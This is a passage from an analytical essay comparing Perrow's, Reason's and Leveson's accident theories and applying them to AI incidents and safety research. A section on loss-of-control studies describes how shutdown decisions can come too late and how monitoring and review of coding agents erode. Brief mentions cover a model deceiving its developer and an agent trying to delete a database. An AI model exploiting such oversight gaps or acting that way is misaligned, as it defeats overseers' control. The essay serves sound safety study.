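| Not given | The model lets a thief use a stolen card |
| Given wrongly | The model blocks an honest traveller's card |
| Wrong time | The block comes after the thief has emptied the account |
| Wrong duration | The block stays on for days after the customer has proved her identity |

The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe action. The model might block an honest traveller's card because its training data contained no travellers, or because of the loop between blocked cards and credit limits. Analysts could find this loop before it did any harm, because drawing the control structure makes them ask which programs use each other's output. They would miss it if they left the credit-limit program out of the drawing.

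*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) as the counterpart of STPA for use after an accident. Investigators identify the constraints that the accident violated and draw the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what feedback it had and why its actions seemed reasonable. They also examine how the structure had changed over the years.

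### Are accidents normal for an industry?

Perrow charted whole industries by how complex and tightly coupled they were. Leveson and colleagues object that the chart is a poor guide to accident rates. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in its most dangerous corner, but airlines have a very low accident rate, and when they wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Mining, which Perrow rated fairly low, has always been dangerous.

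This objection is weaker than it looks, because Perrow was predicting system accidents, which he thought were rare even in nuclear plants. Mines can kill many people through simple failures without contradicting him. Leveson and colleagues make a better point when they object that the comparison covers how likely accidents are but not what kind of harm they do. Perrow noticed that bakeries are safe even though they transform materials, as chemical plants do, and he explained this by calling bakeries linear. A simpler explanation is that a bakery contains little that could poison a town. Similarly, a driverless car can run somebody over and a chatbot can't, even if the two are equally complex.

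They also criticise Perrow's terms as vague, as Hopkins did. Engineers distinguish coupling through time, data, control and structure, while Perrow mostly gives examples. In a footnote, he conceded that he might have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, his chart is not evidence that these properties cause accidents. He suggested testing his scheme on systems he had not examined. AI systems would suit such a test, but someone would have to rate their complexity and coupling before learning how they had failed.

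The most important objection is that coupling is a design choice, not a property of an industry. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and left ample space between aircraft, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Perrow may have been misled by American nuclear power, where the authorities had in effect settled on one basic design. The Cloudflare outage supports this objection because the company had chosen to send new settings everywhere within seconds.

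Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that Perrow was too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or limit the damage. A ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. Permission limits can similarly reduce the damage a coding agent does, even if nobody predicted the failure.

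The claim about redundancy is unfair to Perrow, who also recommended fewer connections and more slack. The remaining disagreement is over whether looser designs can do the same job at an acceptable cost. Dulac and colleagues think they usually can, whereas Perrow thought some technologies would stay too dangerous.

### Chains, barriers and independent holes

Leveson objects that Reason still thinks in chains of events. Larouzee and Le Coze quote her describing the Swiss cheese model as another version of the domino model from the 1930s, in which each event causes the next. Erik Hollnagel calls the Swiss cheese model "complex linear" because it adds latent conditions to the chain but still explains accidents by causes that combine in a line. Leveson and Hollnagel both think this encourages organisations to add barriers when they should be examining how the whole system works.

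The starting point of a causal chain is also arbitrary. In 1995 an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot selected the wrong radio beacon. He typed "R" for Rozo, as shown on his chart, but in the flight computer that letter stood for a beacon near Bogotá. Leveson lists seven explanations, including a careless pilot, poor training, a badly designed computer and the lack of an international standard. Each fits the events, so which one an investigator picks may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

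Leveson also says that the Swiss cheese model assumes the barriers are independent. Suppose the bank has three defences against a faulty update, and each misses one fault in 100. If the misses are independent, all three miss one fault in a million. But if a budget cut has disabled all three for one fault in 1,000, about one in 1,000 gets through. On the space shuttle Challenger, the rubber seal that failed had a backup, but the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second. Confidence in the backup had also helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

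Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics are attacking one drawing, which Reason simplified in 2000 for readers of a medical journal. In a version from 1993, managers' decisions could weaken the defences directly, without an error by anyone at the controls. A 1995 version had two-way arrows to show feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks. Reason claimed that his model was systemic, but never that it was a scientific theory that an experiment could refute. He thought its practical usefulness mattered more.

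The charge that Reason treated failures as independent doesn't fit what he wrote, since he argued that one bad decision at the top could cause trouble at many levels. It fits some of his readers better. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey of health professionals who used the model, in which only about half understood that the arrow through the holes was a path towards an accident. Reason warned in 1997 that the search for remote causes might have gone too far. Larouzee and Le Coze also suspect commercial motives, because Reason co-directed a consultancy and safety experts compete for clients. Such motives may partly explain why the dispute is heated, but they don't show which side is right.

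Leveson's objection about gradual change is harder to answer. Before the 1984 Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff at the plant. Nobody had decided to make the plant dangerous, but each cut brought it closer to the point where any slip could cause a disaster. Leveson argues that if the slip that day had not happened, something else would have set off an accident. An accident may also have happened even if some of the cuts had not been made. If so, an investigator who uses question 1 to look for a decision without which the harm would not have happened could miss the most important cause.

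### Tempe as a control structure

The Tempe crash involved controllers at several levels. A simplified control structure, drawn from the facts that the NTSB established, looks like this:

| Controller | What it was supposed to ensure | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| State of Arizona | Companies tested cars only with adequate safeguards | A safety plan or statement of compliance from ATG |
| ATG's managers | An alert operator backed up the software | Routine reviews of the operator recordings |
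| Operator | The car braked when the software failed to | An alarm when the emergency began |
| Driving software | The car kept clear of people | Herzberg's earlier positions, which it discarded whenever her class changed |
| Volvo's emergency braking | The vehicle braked for pedestrians | None that mattered, because ATG had switched the system off |

The drawing shows that the software and the operator each depended on the other. The one-second delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road, and she had some reason to think that the software would handle the situation. Leveson and colleagues warn about situations in which two decision makers each assume that the other is taking the necessary action. They also cite a suggestion that accidents are most likely where several controllers share one process. Three controllers could have applied the Volvo's brakes, but ATG had switched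 off one and delayed another.

Arizona relied on ATG to test safely, and ATG relied on its operators to watch the road, but neither Arizona nor ATG collected enough information to know whether this was happening. The federal regulator, NHTSA, had little information either. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA require companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety self-assessments, and NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation in a letter.

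Under the five questions, the crash was a latent-condition accident because ATG's managers could have recognised the danger. The control structure also addresses why the managers failed to act on it and what information would have made them do so, which the questions leave out. Each gap in its last column suggests a remedy. The control structure also helps with Three Mile Island, where the classification depended on whose knowledge counted. In STAMP's terms, the operators lacked a channel for learning what had happened at Davis-Besse.

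But a control structure can't show whether a gap was recognisable at the time. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' Cruise used two people in each test car, which is evidence that ATG was ignoring a known precaution. That evidence is relevant to question 2, but the drawing can't include it. The drawing also doesn't distinguish minor gaps from serious ones, although the missing paperwork in Arizona probably mattered less than the unwatched recordings. The two methods therefore work best together, with the questions used to establish what people could have known and the control structure used to identify possible changes.

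Other systems methods can serve a similar purpose. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods, including CAST, to the Tempe crash to help design a British programme for investigating road collisions. A journal article with the same title recommended AcciMap, which charts contributing factors at each level from government down to equipment. Someone could accept Leveson's criticism of event chains and still prefer a method other than hers.

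### Applying the approach to AI

According to Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Dobbe argued in 2022 for using STPA in AI safety. That year, for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. After a five-minute introduction to STPA, most had about ten minutes to discuss it. They liked its structure and that it starts from what people could lose. But they found it hard to decide where a system ends, and harder still to draw a control structure for a model itself. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

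These first impressions show what might stop companies from using STPA, but not whether it finds real hazards. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius also noted that the leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method of finding hazards.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI system. The prompts cover a simple system with one controller. They don't yet fully address groups of agents or systems that modify their own training, which are among the cases that worry safety researchers most.

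The most detailed of these studies is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). It uses public documents to model an imaginary AI developer whose own engineers use a coding agent, and analyses the developer with STPA and two related methods.

The first method, STECA, checks whether a planned control structure is complete. The analysis showed that the published frameworks mention several important tasks, such as reporting incidents and pausing a deployment, without naming anyone to do them. The frameworks name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can scale it back. The STPA analysis then identified ways a sound decision could come too late. For example, staff might correctly decide to shut down an agent, but only after waiting for an internal procedure or a delayed alert.

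The third method, FRAM, looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation in people's work when nothing has failed. It produced four patterns:

- Staff gradually relax permissions, monitoring and reviews together, because all of them are under the same pressure to work faster.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent's code and tests fill the codebase until they become the standard for judging its later work.
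- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking the code against the explanation instead of judging it independently.

The first pattern resembles Bhopal and shows why defences may not be independent. None of the four requires an agent to evade its monitors deliberately. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it is poorly suited to an agent working against its controls.

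Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not check whether any of the patterns occurs in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different structure and find different hazards. They discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They used a language model to generate some of the scenarios, which they then reviewed.

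That use of language models creates hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analysis. The hazards it identified include unlogged calls to the model, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

### What the method costs and what it leaves open

STPA is laborious. Even for an imaginary company, Carlucci and colleagues had to leave out most of the detail to keep their models manageable. But in a pilot at Google that Mylius describes, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be a small effort for a large company. However, it is easier to say which incidents an analysis would have prevented after they have happened.

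CAST, like any investigation, is subject to hindsight bias, although asking why each person's actions seemed reasonable at the time reduces it. STPA is less exposed because analysts can write down the hazards before an accident. A published analysis can then count as a warning under question 2. For example, Carlucci and colleagues described in June 2026 how a slow internal procedure could make a developer's shutdown command arrive too late. If this happens in 2027, the developer will find it hard to call it unforeseeable.

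A deeper problem is that no accident could count against STAMP. If a constraint is whatever would have prevented the loss, every accident violates one. Reason admitted that his own model was irrefutable in a similar way. Being irrefutable matters little for a design tool, but it means that STAMP can't settle the dispute between Reason and Perrow. An investigator could say, correctly, that Anthropic's engineers lacked feedback about the tokens its compiler bug was dropping. But the classification depends on whether they had any reason to look for a second bug, and that finding leaves the question open.

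Leveson's STAMP also provides no way to decide whether to abandon a technology. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not address whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender, which STPA might make slightly safer without answering the objection that nobody should automate the task. Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers can inform a decision about acceptable risk but can't make it for everyone else, because it involves moral and political questions. Perrow was willing to answer those questions and would have given up nuclear power, though his theory may be too vague to justify that conclusion.

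## What the record of AI incidents shows, and what it cannot show

Nearly every well-documented AI failure has an earlier decision behind it that somebody could have questioned. But failures usually become well documented because somebody died, sued or held an inquiry, so these cases may not be typical. Researchers have also counted the causes of hundreds of less famous incidents. Their counts show what tends to go wrong, but hardly any record whether anyone could have recognised the danger beforehand, which is what Reason and Perrow disagree about.

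### Counts of AI failures

Most counts draw on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of press reports about harm and near misses involving AI. It opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorted a random sample of 200 incidents into six categories by how the harm came about. Three cover intentional harm: systems built to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures (errors, malfunctions and bias), failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which a system causes simply by being used in a particular setting. An incident could belong to several categories.

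AI failures were the largest group, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. Hoffmann infers from the 89 failures that organisations keep using AI for jobs it can't yet do reliably. That pattern would support Reason's explanation, but the count does not establish it, because "AI failure" describes only how the harm happened. The Tempe crash would count as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, but neither category covers the fact that Uber's managers had already caught 18 operators with phones.

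Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, coded all 874 incidents in the database on 13 January 2025, using categories taken from interviews with 16 software developers. Two people labelled each incident independently and then resolved their disagreements. In the trial rounds they reached a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

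| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Problem in the data used to adapt a model | 66 | 7.6% |
| Poor handling of stored data or models | 27 | 3.1% |
| Leak of private data | 18 | 2.1% |
| Problem in the original training data | 4 | 0.5% |

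The shares add up to more than 100% because the average incident has about 1.5 labels. Problems in the original training data appear in only four incidents, yet 96% of the developers who answered the study's survey rated checking that data as very or extremely important. Gao and colleagues explain this gap by noting that the database records what users see, which is more plausible than developers worrying too much. A reporter can see that a chatbot insulted somebody but not which documents it learned from. Good agreement between coders does not solve this, since two people who read the same article will tend to label it the same way even when it leaves out the cause.

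The database also hosts a taxonomy of technical causes called GMF, for "goals, methods and failures". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* explains that coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential" because press reports often lack technical detail. The most common known cause, with 68 incidents, is generalization failure, in which a model does badly on cases unlike those it learned from. Unsafe exposure or access follows with 47, lack of transparency with 42 and distributional bias with 39. The most common potential cause is a limited dataset, with 26 incidents. Of these labels, this one comes closest to naming a decision somebody made, but it is not among the five most common known causes. Coders can apparently tell from the reports that a model generalised badly, but they usually have to guess why.

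GMF covers only technical causes, according to *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), so it cannot record a decision to cut staff as a cause. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that nobody has applied any of the database's taxonomies, of which GMF is one, to every incident. Another, which classifies harms, covered only 214 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. Gao and colleagues coded every incident then in the database, but by type of failure rather than underlying cause.

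### A count of interactions

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers coded where each failure began and how it spread, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84. In 51% of the incidents, the system failed silently, passing its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew worse as it passed through others.

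These failures look like the interactions Perrow described, but many were probably foreseeable. In one incident, a company used a search component to find documents and a language model to write answers from them. The search component converted both documents and questions into lists of numbers and looked for close matches. A scheduled job switched the documents to a new conversion model but left the questions on the old one. The search component then returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained.

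No part had broken, but the two conversions obviously had to match, and testing the updated system on a few old questions would have exposed the problem. By the five-question test, this was a latent-condition accident. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how often system accidents happen.

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and introduced faults into it. Automatic checks on the quality of what passed between components caught 73% of the silent failures. This suggests that general precautions can catch many interactions nobody predicted in detail. But the researchers introduced one fault at a time, from their own list of 23 types, so the experiment could not show how well the checks handle a combination nobody has thought of.

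### The nuclear comparison

Reason had better data in 1990. Of the 387 root causes in his 180 nuclear events, only 5% were classed as "other" or unknown. By comparison, Hoffmann could not fully classify 48 incidents, or 24% of the sample.

The industry's analysts classified 52% of the causes as human performance problems. Of these, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation and 18% were lack of knowledge or training. Deficient procedures were therefore about 22% of all causes, nearly three times the share for failure to follow procedures (about 8%). No count of AI incidents lets us compare deficient procedures with failure to follow procedures. Gao and colleagues found irresponsible or unintended use in 31% of incidents, but that category mostly concerns customers, who are not operators in Reason's sense.

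Even the nuclear figures do not settle the dispute with Perrow. The analysts found about two root causes per event and counted each one separately. An event in which three trivial faults combined would add three causes to the total, which would not show that the combination caused the harm. Perrow would also have expected most of the causes to involve human error, because people design, build and maintain every part of a reactor.

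### How cases get into the record

Paul and Nandy included only incidents in systems with several AI components, which can make cascades look more common than they are among all AI incidents. If 100 of 1,000 incidents happened in such systems, 34 of those involved a cascade, and no other incident did, cascades would make up 3.4% of all incidents but 34% of those in a study limited to the 100. Paul and Nandy also required a documented root cause and excluded organisational failures, so they could hardly have found that understaffing was the main problem.

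Press reports also tend to miss harm that isn't tied to a particular event. Hoffmann gives the example of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. After the Chicago police adopted it, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. The harm came from adding the system to a police force with limited staff, which is the kind of interaction that interests Perrow and Leveson. It took a statistical evaluation to find this harm, and Hoffmann thinks that databases probably under-represent such cases.

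The mix of incidents also changes with the technology and with what reporters find interesting. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in the database and found some malicious intent in eight, or 9%. By January 2025, Gao and colleagues found malicious use in 28%. The two studies defined malice differently, but much of the increase is probably real, because image and voice generators have made fraud and impersonation easier. An increase in malicious use reduces the share of every other cause, even if those causes are as common as before.

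People who classify AI incidents can seldom fill in what press reports leave out. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Since the people who run the database began asking the organisations involved for official responses, they have obtained one for only 5.8% of new incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) studied 499 incidents and associated most of them with the way people used the systems. But the study recorded the technical or user problem closest to the harm, and it could not examine a system's components. Latent conditions are usually far from the harm, and interactions happen between components, so this method will tend to miss both.

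Coding rules can exclude causes in advance. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) uses 283 cases from a collection of more than 800, selected to focus on failures of the technology itself rather than "meta" failures in the surrounding infrastructure or environment. That selection suited the paper's purpose of showing that much AI does not work, but readers can't infer from it that surrounding conditions seldom matter.

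Official inquiries, by contrast, tend to look for decisions that somebody could have made differently, because they exist partly to recommend changes. The commission on Three Mile Island concluded that people had failed to communicate. Perrow called this explanation "the phlogiston of organizational problems", after the imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain fire. He complained that investigators can find a failure of communication behind almost any accident.

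Perrow wrote in 1981 that owners most like to call an accident unique, because nobody is liable for a freak event. Their second choice is "discrete". They avoid "normal" because that would mean admitting both liability and the certainty of further accidents. When the owner of an AI system writes the only account of a failure, that account will therefore tend to describe one bug and one fix, unless the owner is trying to explain away an ignored warning.

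| Type of record | What it tends to leave out | Explanation it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports | Decisions inside organisations, and links between components | Neither |
| Official inquiries | Combinations that no recommendation could have prevented | Latent-condition |
| Owners' accounts | Interactions, if one fix will satisfy customers | Latent-condition, or a simple part failure |
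| Studies of systems with several components | Simple failures and management decisions | System |

### How much twenty findings prove

The latent-condition account is the claim that recognisable earlier decisions explain most AI accidents. Suppose investigators examine twenty accidents and find such a decision behind every one. How strongly this supports the account depends on how often they would find one even if the account were wrong.

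Suppose they find one in 95% of accidents if the account is right and in 90% if it is wrong. The second figure is high because every AI system has a history of choices about data, testing and release. Each finding then multiplies the odds in favour of the account by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Twenty findings multiply them by:

(0.95 ÷ 0.90)^20 ≈ 2.9

Somebody who started with even odds would end up about 75% confident in the account. The gain from twenty investigations is modest because we would expect nineteen such findings in twenty cases if the account is true and eighteen if it is false. The calculation also assumes that the findings are independent. If one analyst studied all twenty cases with a method that always finds a decision, the findings would provide no evidence either way.

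Other findings would shift the odds more. The first two rows of the table below repeat the figures already given, and the figures in the other rows are guesses for illustration.

| Finding in one accident | Chance if the account is right | Chance if it is wrong | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision contributed | 95% | 90% | Multiplied by 1.06 |
| No earlier decision contributed | 5% | 10% | Halved |
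| Somebody had described the mechanism beforehand | 60% | 20% | Tripled |
| Nobody had described it | 40% | 80% | Halved |
| Engineers had looked for the harmful combination and missed it | 2% | 10% | Divided by 5 |

On these figures, a single warning that described the mechanism, such as Michelson's report before Three Mile Island, is as strong evidence as all twenty earlier decisions combined. Finding such warnings in twelve of twenty accidents would multiply the odds by about 2,000, while finding them in only four would divide the odds by about 800. Investigators therefore need to report the accidents without a warning as well as those with one. A single well-documented case of engineers who searched for the dangerous combination and missed it would more than cancel the evidence from the twenty earlier decisions.

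Hindsight bias makes the 20% in the third row the hardest figure to justify. If a thorough search would turn up a warning in 80% of accidents when the account is right and in 60% when it is wrong, each accident with a warning multiplies the odds that the account is right by only about 1.3. A strict rule about which warnings count makes them rarer but more informative.

Even very high odds in favour of the latent-condition account would show only that system accidents explain few AI failures so far, as Perrow would have expected. Showing that latent conditions explain most AI accidents would also require a fair sample, while one convincing case would be enough to show that system accidents can happen in AI.

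### The case for ignored warnings

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They think people mistake these disasters for freak accidents. They see the same pressures in AI companies, such as constant rush, a reluctance to hear bad news and a belief that better technology will solve organisational problems. Their remedies include senior safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for flaws.

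Their evidence is strong for some of the disasters. For example, engineers had documented damage to Challenger's seals on earlier flights. The evidence is weaker for AI. In the case of the health-cost model, they write that the developers were worried about bias but did not see that predicting cost would introduce it. The danger was recognisable, but the developers did not knowingly ignore it.

Kroll and colleagues also borrow from Perrow. They write that designers would probably have changed a system if they had foreseen how it could fail. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the hazards were well known. Perhaps some people knew about the hazards and the designers did not, as happened before Three Mile Island. But then the main problem is that warnings don't reach designers, and pressure to ignore warnings matters less.

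Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. Contractors often work in a fixed sequence, from requirements through design to testing, so the soldiers and sailors who will use a system first try it after changes have become expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing controls, hidden faults, and known faults that nobody fixes.

In 1991, a Patriot missile defence system failed to stop a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's timing became less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Although the system was complex and tightly coupled, this was a latent-condition accident.

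Ding's main cases are three accidents and one success, the software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Its developers worked in short cycles with regular user feedback. The success strengthens the argument because the suspected cause was absent and the outcome was better, though one case can't rule out other explanations. All four cases involve conventional software, so they provide little evidence about faults that arise when a model is trained. Ding also concedes that some failures fit Perrow's theory better. In 1979, American warning computers reported a large Soviet attack after somebody inserted a training tape while a circuit was briefly failing, a coincidence that was hard to predict.

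### Normalization of deviance

People can also notice a danger and gradually stop regarding it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Vaughan thought the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and had not knowingly gambled.

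Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They describe four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure:** the people who urge caution have to justify every delay.
- **False assurance from success:** a release without a disaster counts as evidence that the next one will be safe.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
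- **Weakening oversight:** regulators come to rely on the companies they supervise.

The paper traces these four mechanisms through Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that all four are now at work in the leading AI companies. Its evidence includes the public resignations of safety researchers and the fact that companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

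The idea exposes a difficulty with question 2, which treats a danger as either recognised or not. A company whose staff noted a problem fifty times and saw no harm may have recognised the danger less clearly at the end than at the beginning. The accident that follows still counts as a latent-condition accident, because staff recorded the problem. But asking staff to report more problems would not help if they had already reported this one and come to accept it. Barkett and colleagues recommend that every new generation of models have its own evidence of safety, and that managers answer each safety objection in writing.

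They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to disaster. Almost every company in a competitive industry is under production pressure, yet most of these companies' products never cause a catastrophe. The comparison supports taking precautions, but it is weak evidence for their claim that AI companies are in a "pre-disaster period".

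### The case for expecting system accidents

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before AI had a normal accident. They argued that large models are already complex, because nobody can trace how they reach an answer. Older translation software worked in separate steps that engineers could check, but a modern model does everything at once. They conceded that AI was not yet tightly coupled, since few systems passed one model's output straight to another, but they expected this to change. To Perrow's factors of complexity and tight coupling, they added that AI is easy to obtain and that developers release it when it works only most of the time.

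The prediction about coupling has come true. Paul and Nandy found 150 failures in systems that link several AI components, and coding agents now run long sequences of commands without anyone approving each step. The prediction about accidents is harder to judge. Bianchi and colleagues cited Chernobyl as a disaster of the kind Perrow described, although Perrow blamed it on large, avoidable mistakes. Their AI examples include England's 2020 exam grades, where the main danger was foreseeable. The best later candidate for a system accident is the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, which did modest harm.

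Williams and Yampolskiy also expect more normal accidents as AI makes systems harder for their operators to understand. One of their examples is from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began to use controllers that adjusted themselves to the machine they were running. Some worked steadily for a long time, swung wildly for a while and then settled down again. During the steady periods, the controller's input varied too little to keep its settings accurate, so they slowly drifted. The added complexity had created a new kind of failure, which a simpler controller would not have had. Something similar could happen to a model that keeps learning in use.

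Their review of 92 incidents does not test the prediction, because it records only whether anyone meant harm. They advise investigators to study the properties of systems near accidents instead of searching for a root cause. That would keep investigators from blaming every accident on a bad decision, but if they study only systems that failed, they will find complexity just as easily.

"Only a matter of time" is also a weak prediction unless it comes with a date. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who argue that inevitability does not matter in practice if the expected wait for an accident is longer than the life of the system. The bank could ignore a combination of faults that it expects once in 10,000 years, but not one that it expects every three years.

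### Comparing systems that failed with systems that did not

Researchers in both camps mostly study failures, so they can't say how common the cause they favor is among systems that work. Perrow's complaint about investigators who never inspect plants that ran without trouble applies to nearly all this research.

Suppose auditors inspect 1,000 AI systems and find that 200 send new settings everywhere at once, without a trial on a small group. Over the next year, 20 of the 1,000 have serious accidents. If 15 of the 20 are among those 200 systems, their accident rate is 7.5%, compared with about 0.6% for the others. That would be good evidence that a routine check can identify dangerous systems in advance, as Reason hoped, though the auditors would have to check that the 200 were not riskier in other ways. If only four of the accidents are among the 200, the rate is 2% in both groups, and the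 practice would not have predicted accidents, even though investigators could point to it in four post-mortems.

Testing Perrow's theory requires rating each system's complexity and coupling before accidents happen, and the same audit could supply those ratings. The theory would gain support if the highest-rated systems had more accidents from unforeseen combinations of failures than lower-rated systems that were equally well managed.

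Nobody has published such a study of AI, and the necessary records barely exist. Records of near misses would help, because near misses are more common than disasters and often involve the same mechanisms. Much of the evidence that the Three Mile Island accident was foreseeable comes from a near miss at Davis-Besse. According to Sidhu and colleagues, other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents in which harm has occurred. California's law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. Neither law covers an ordinary near miss, such as a coding agent that tries to delete a database but lacks permission.
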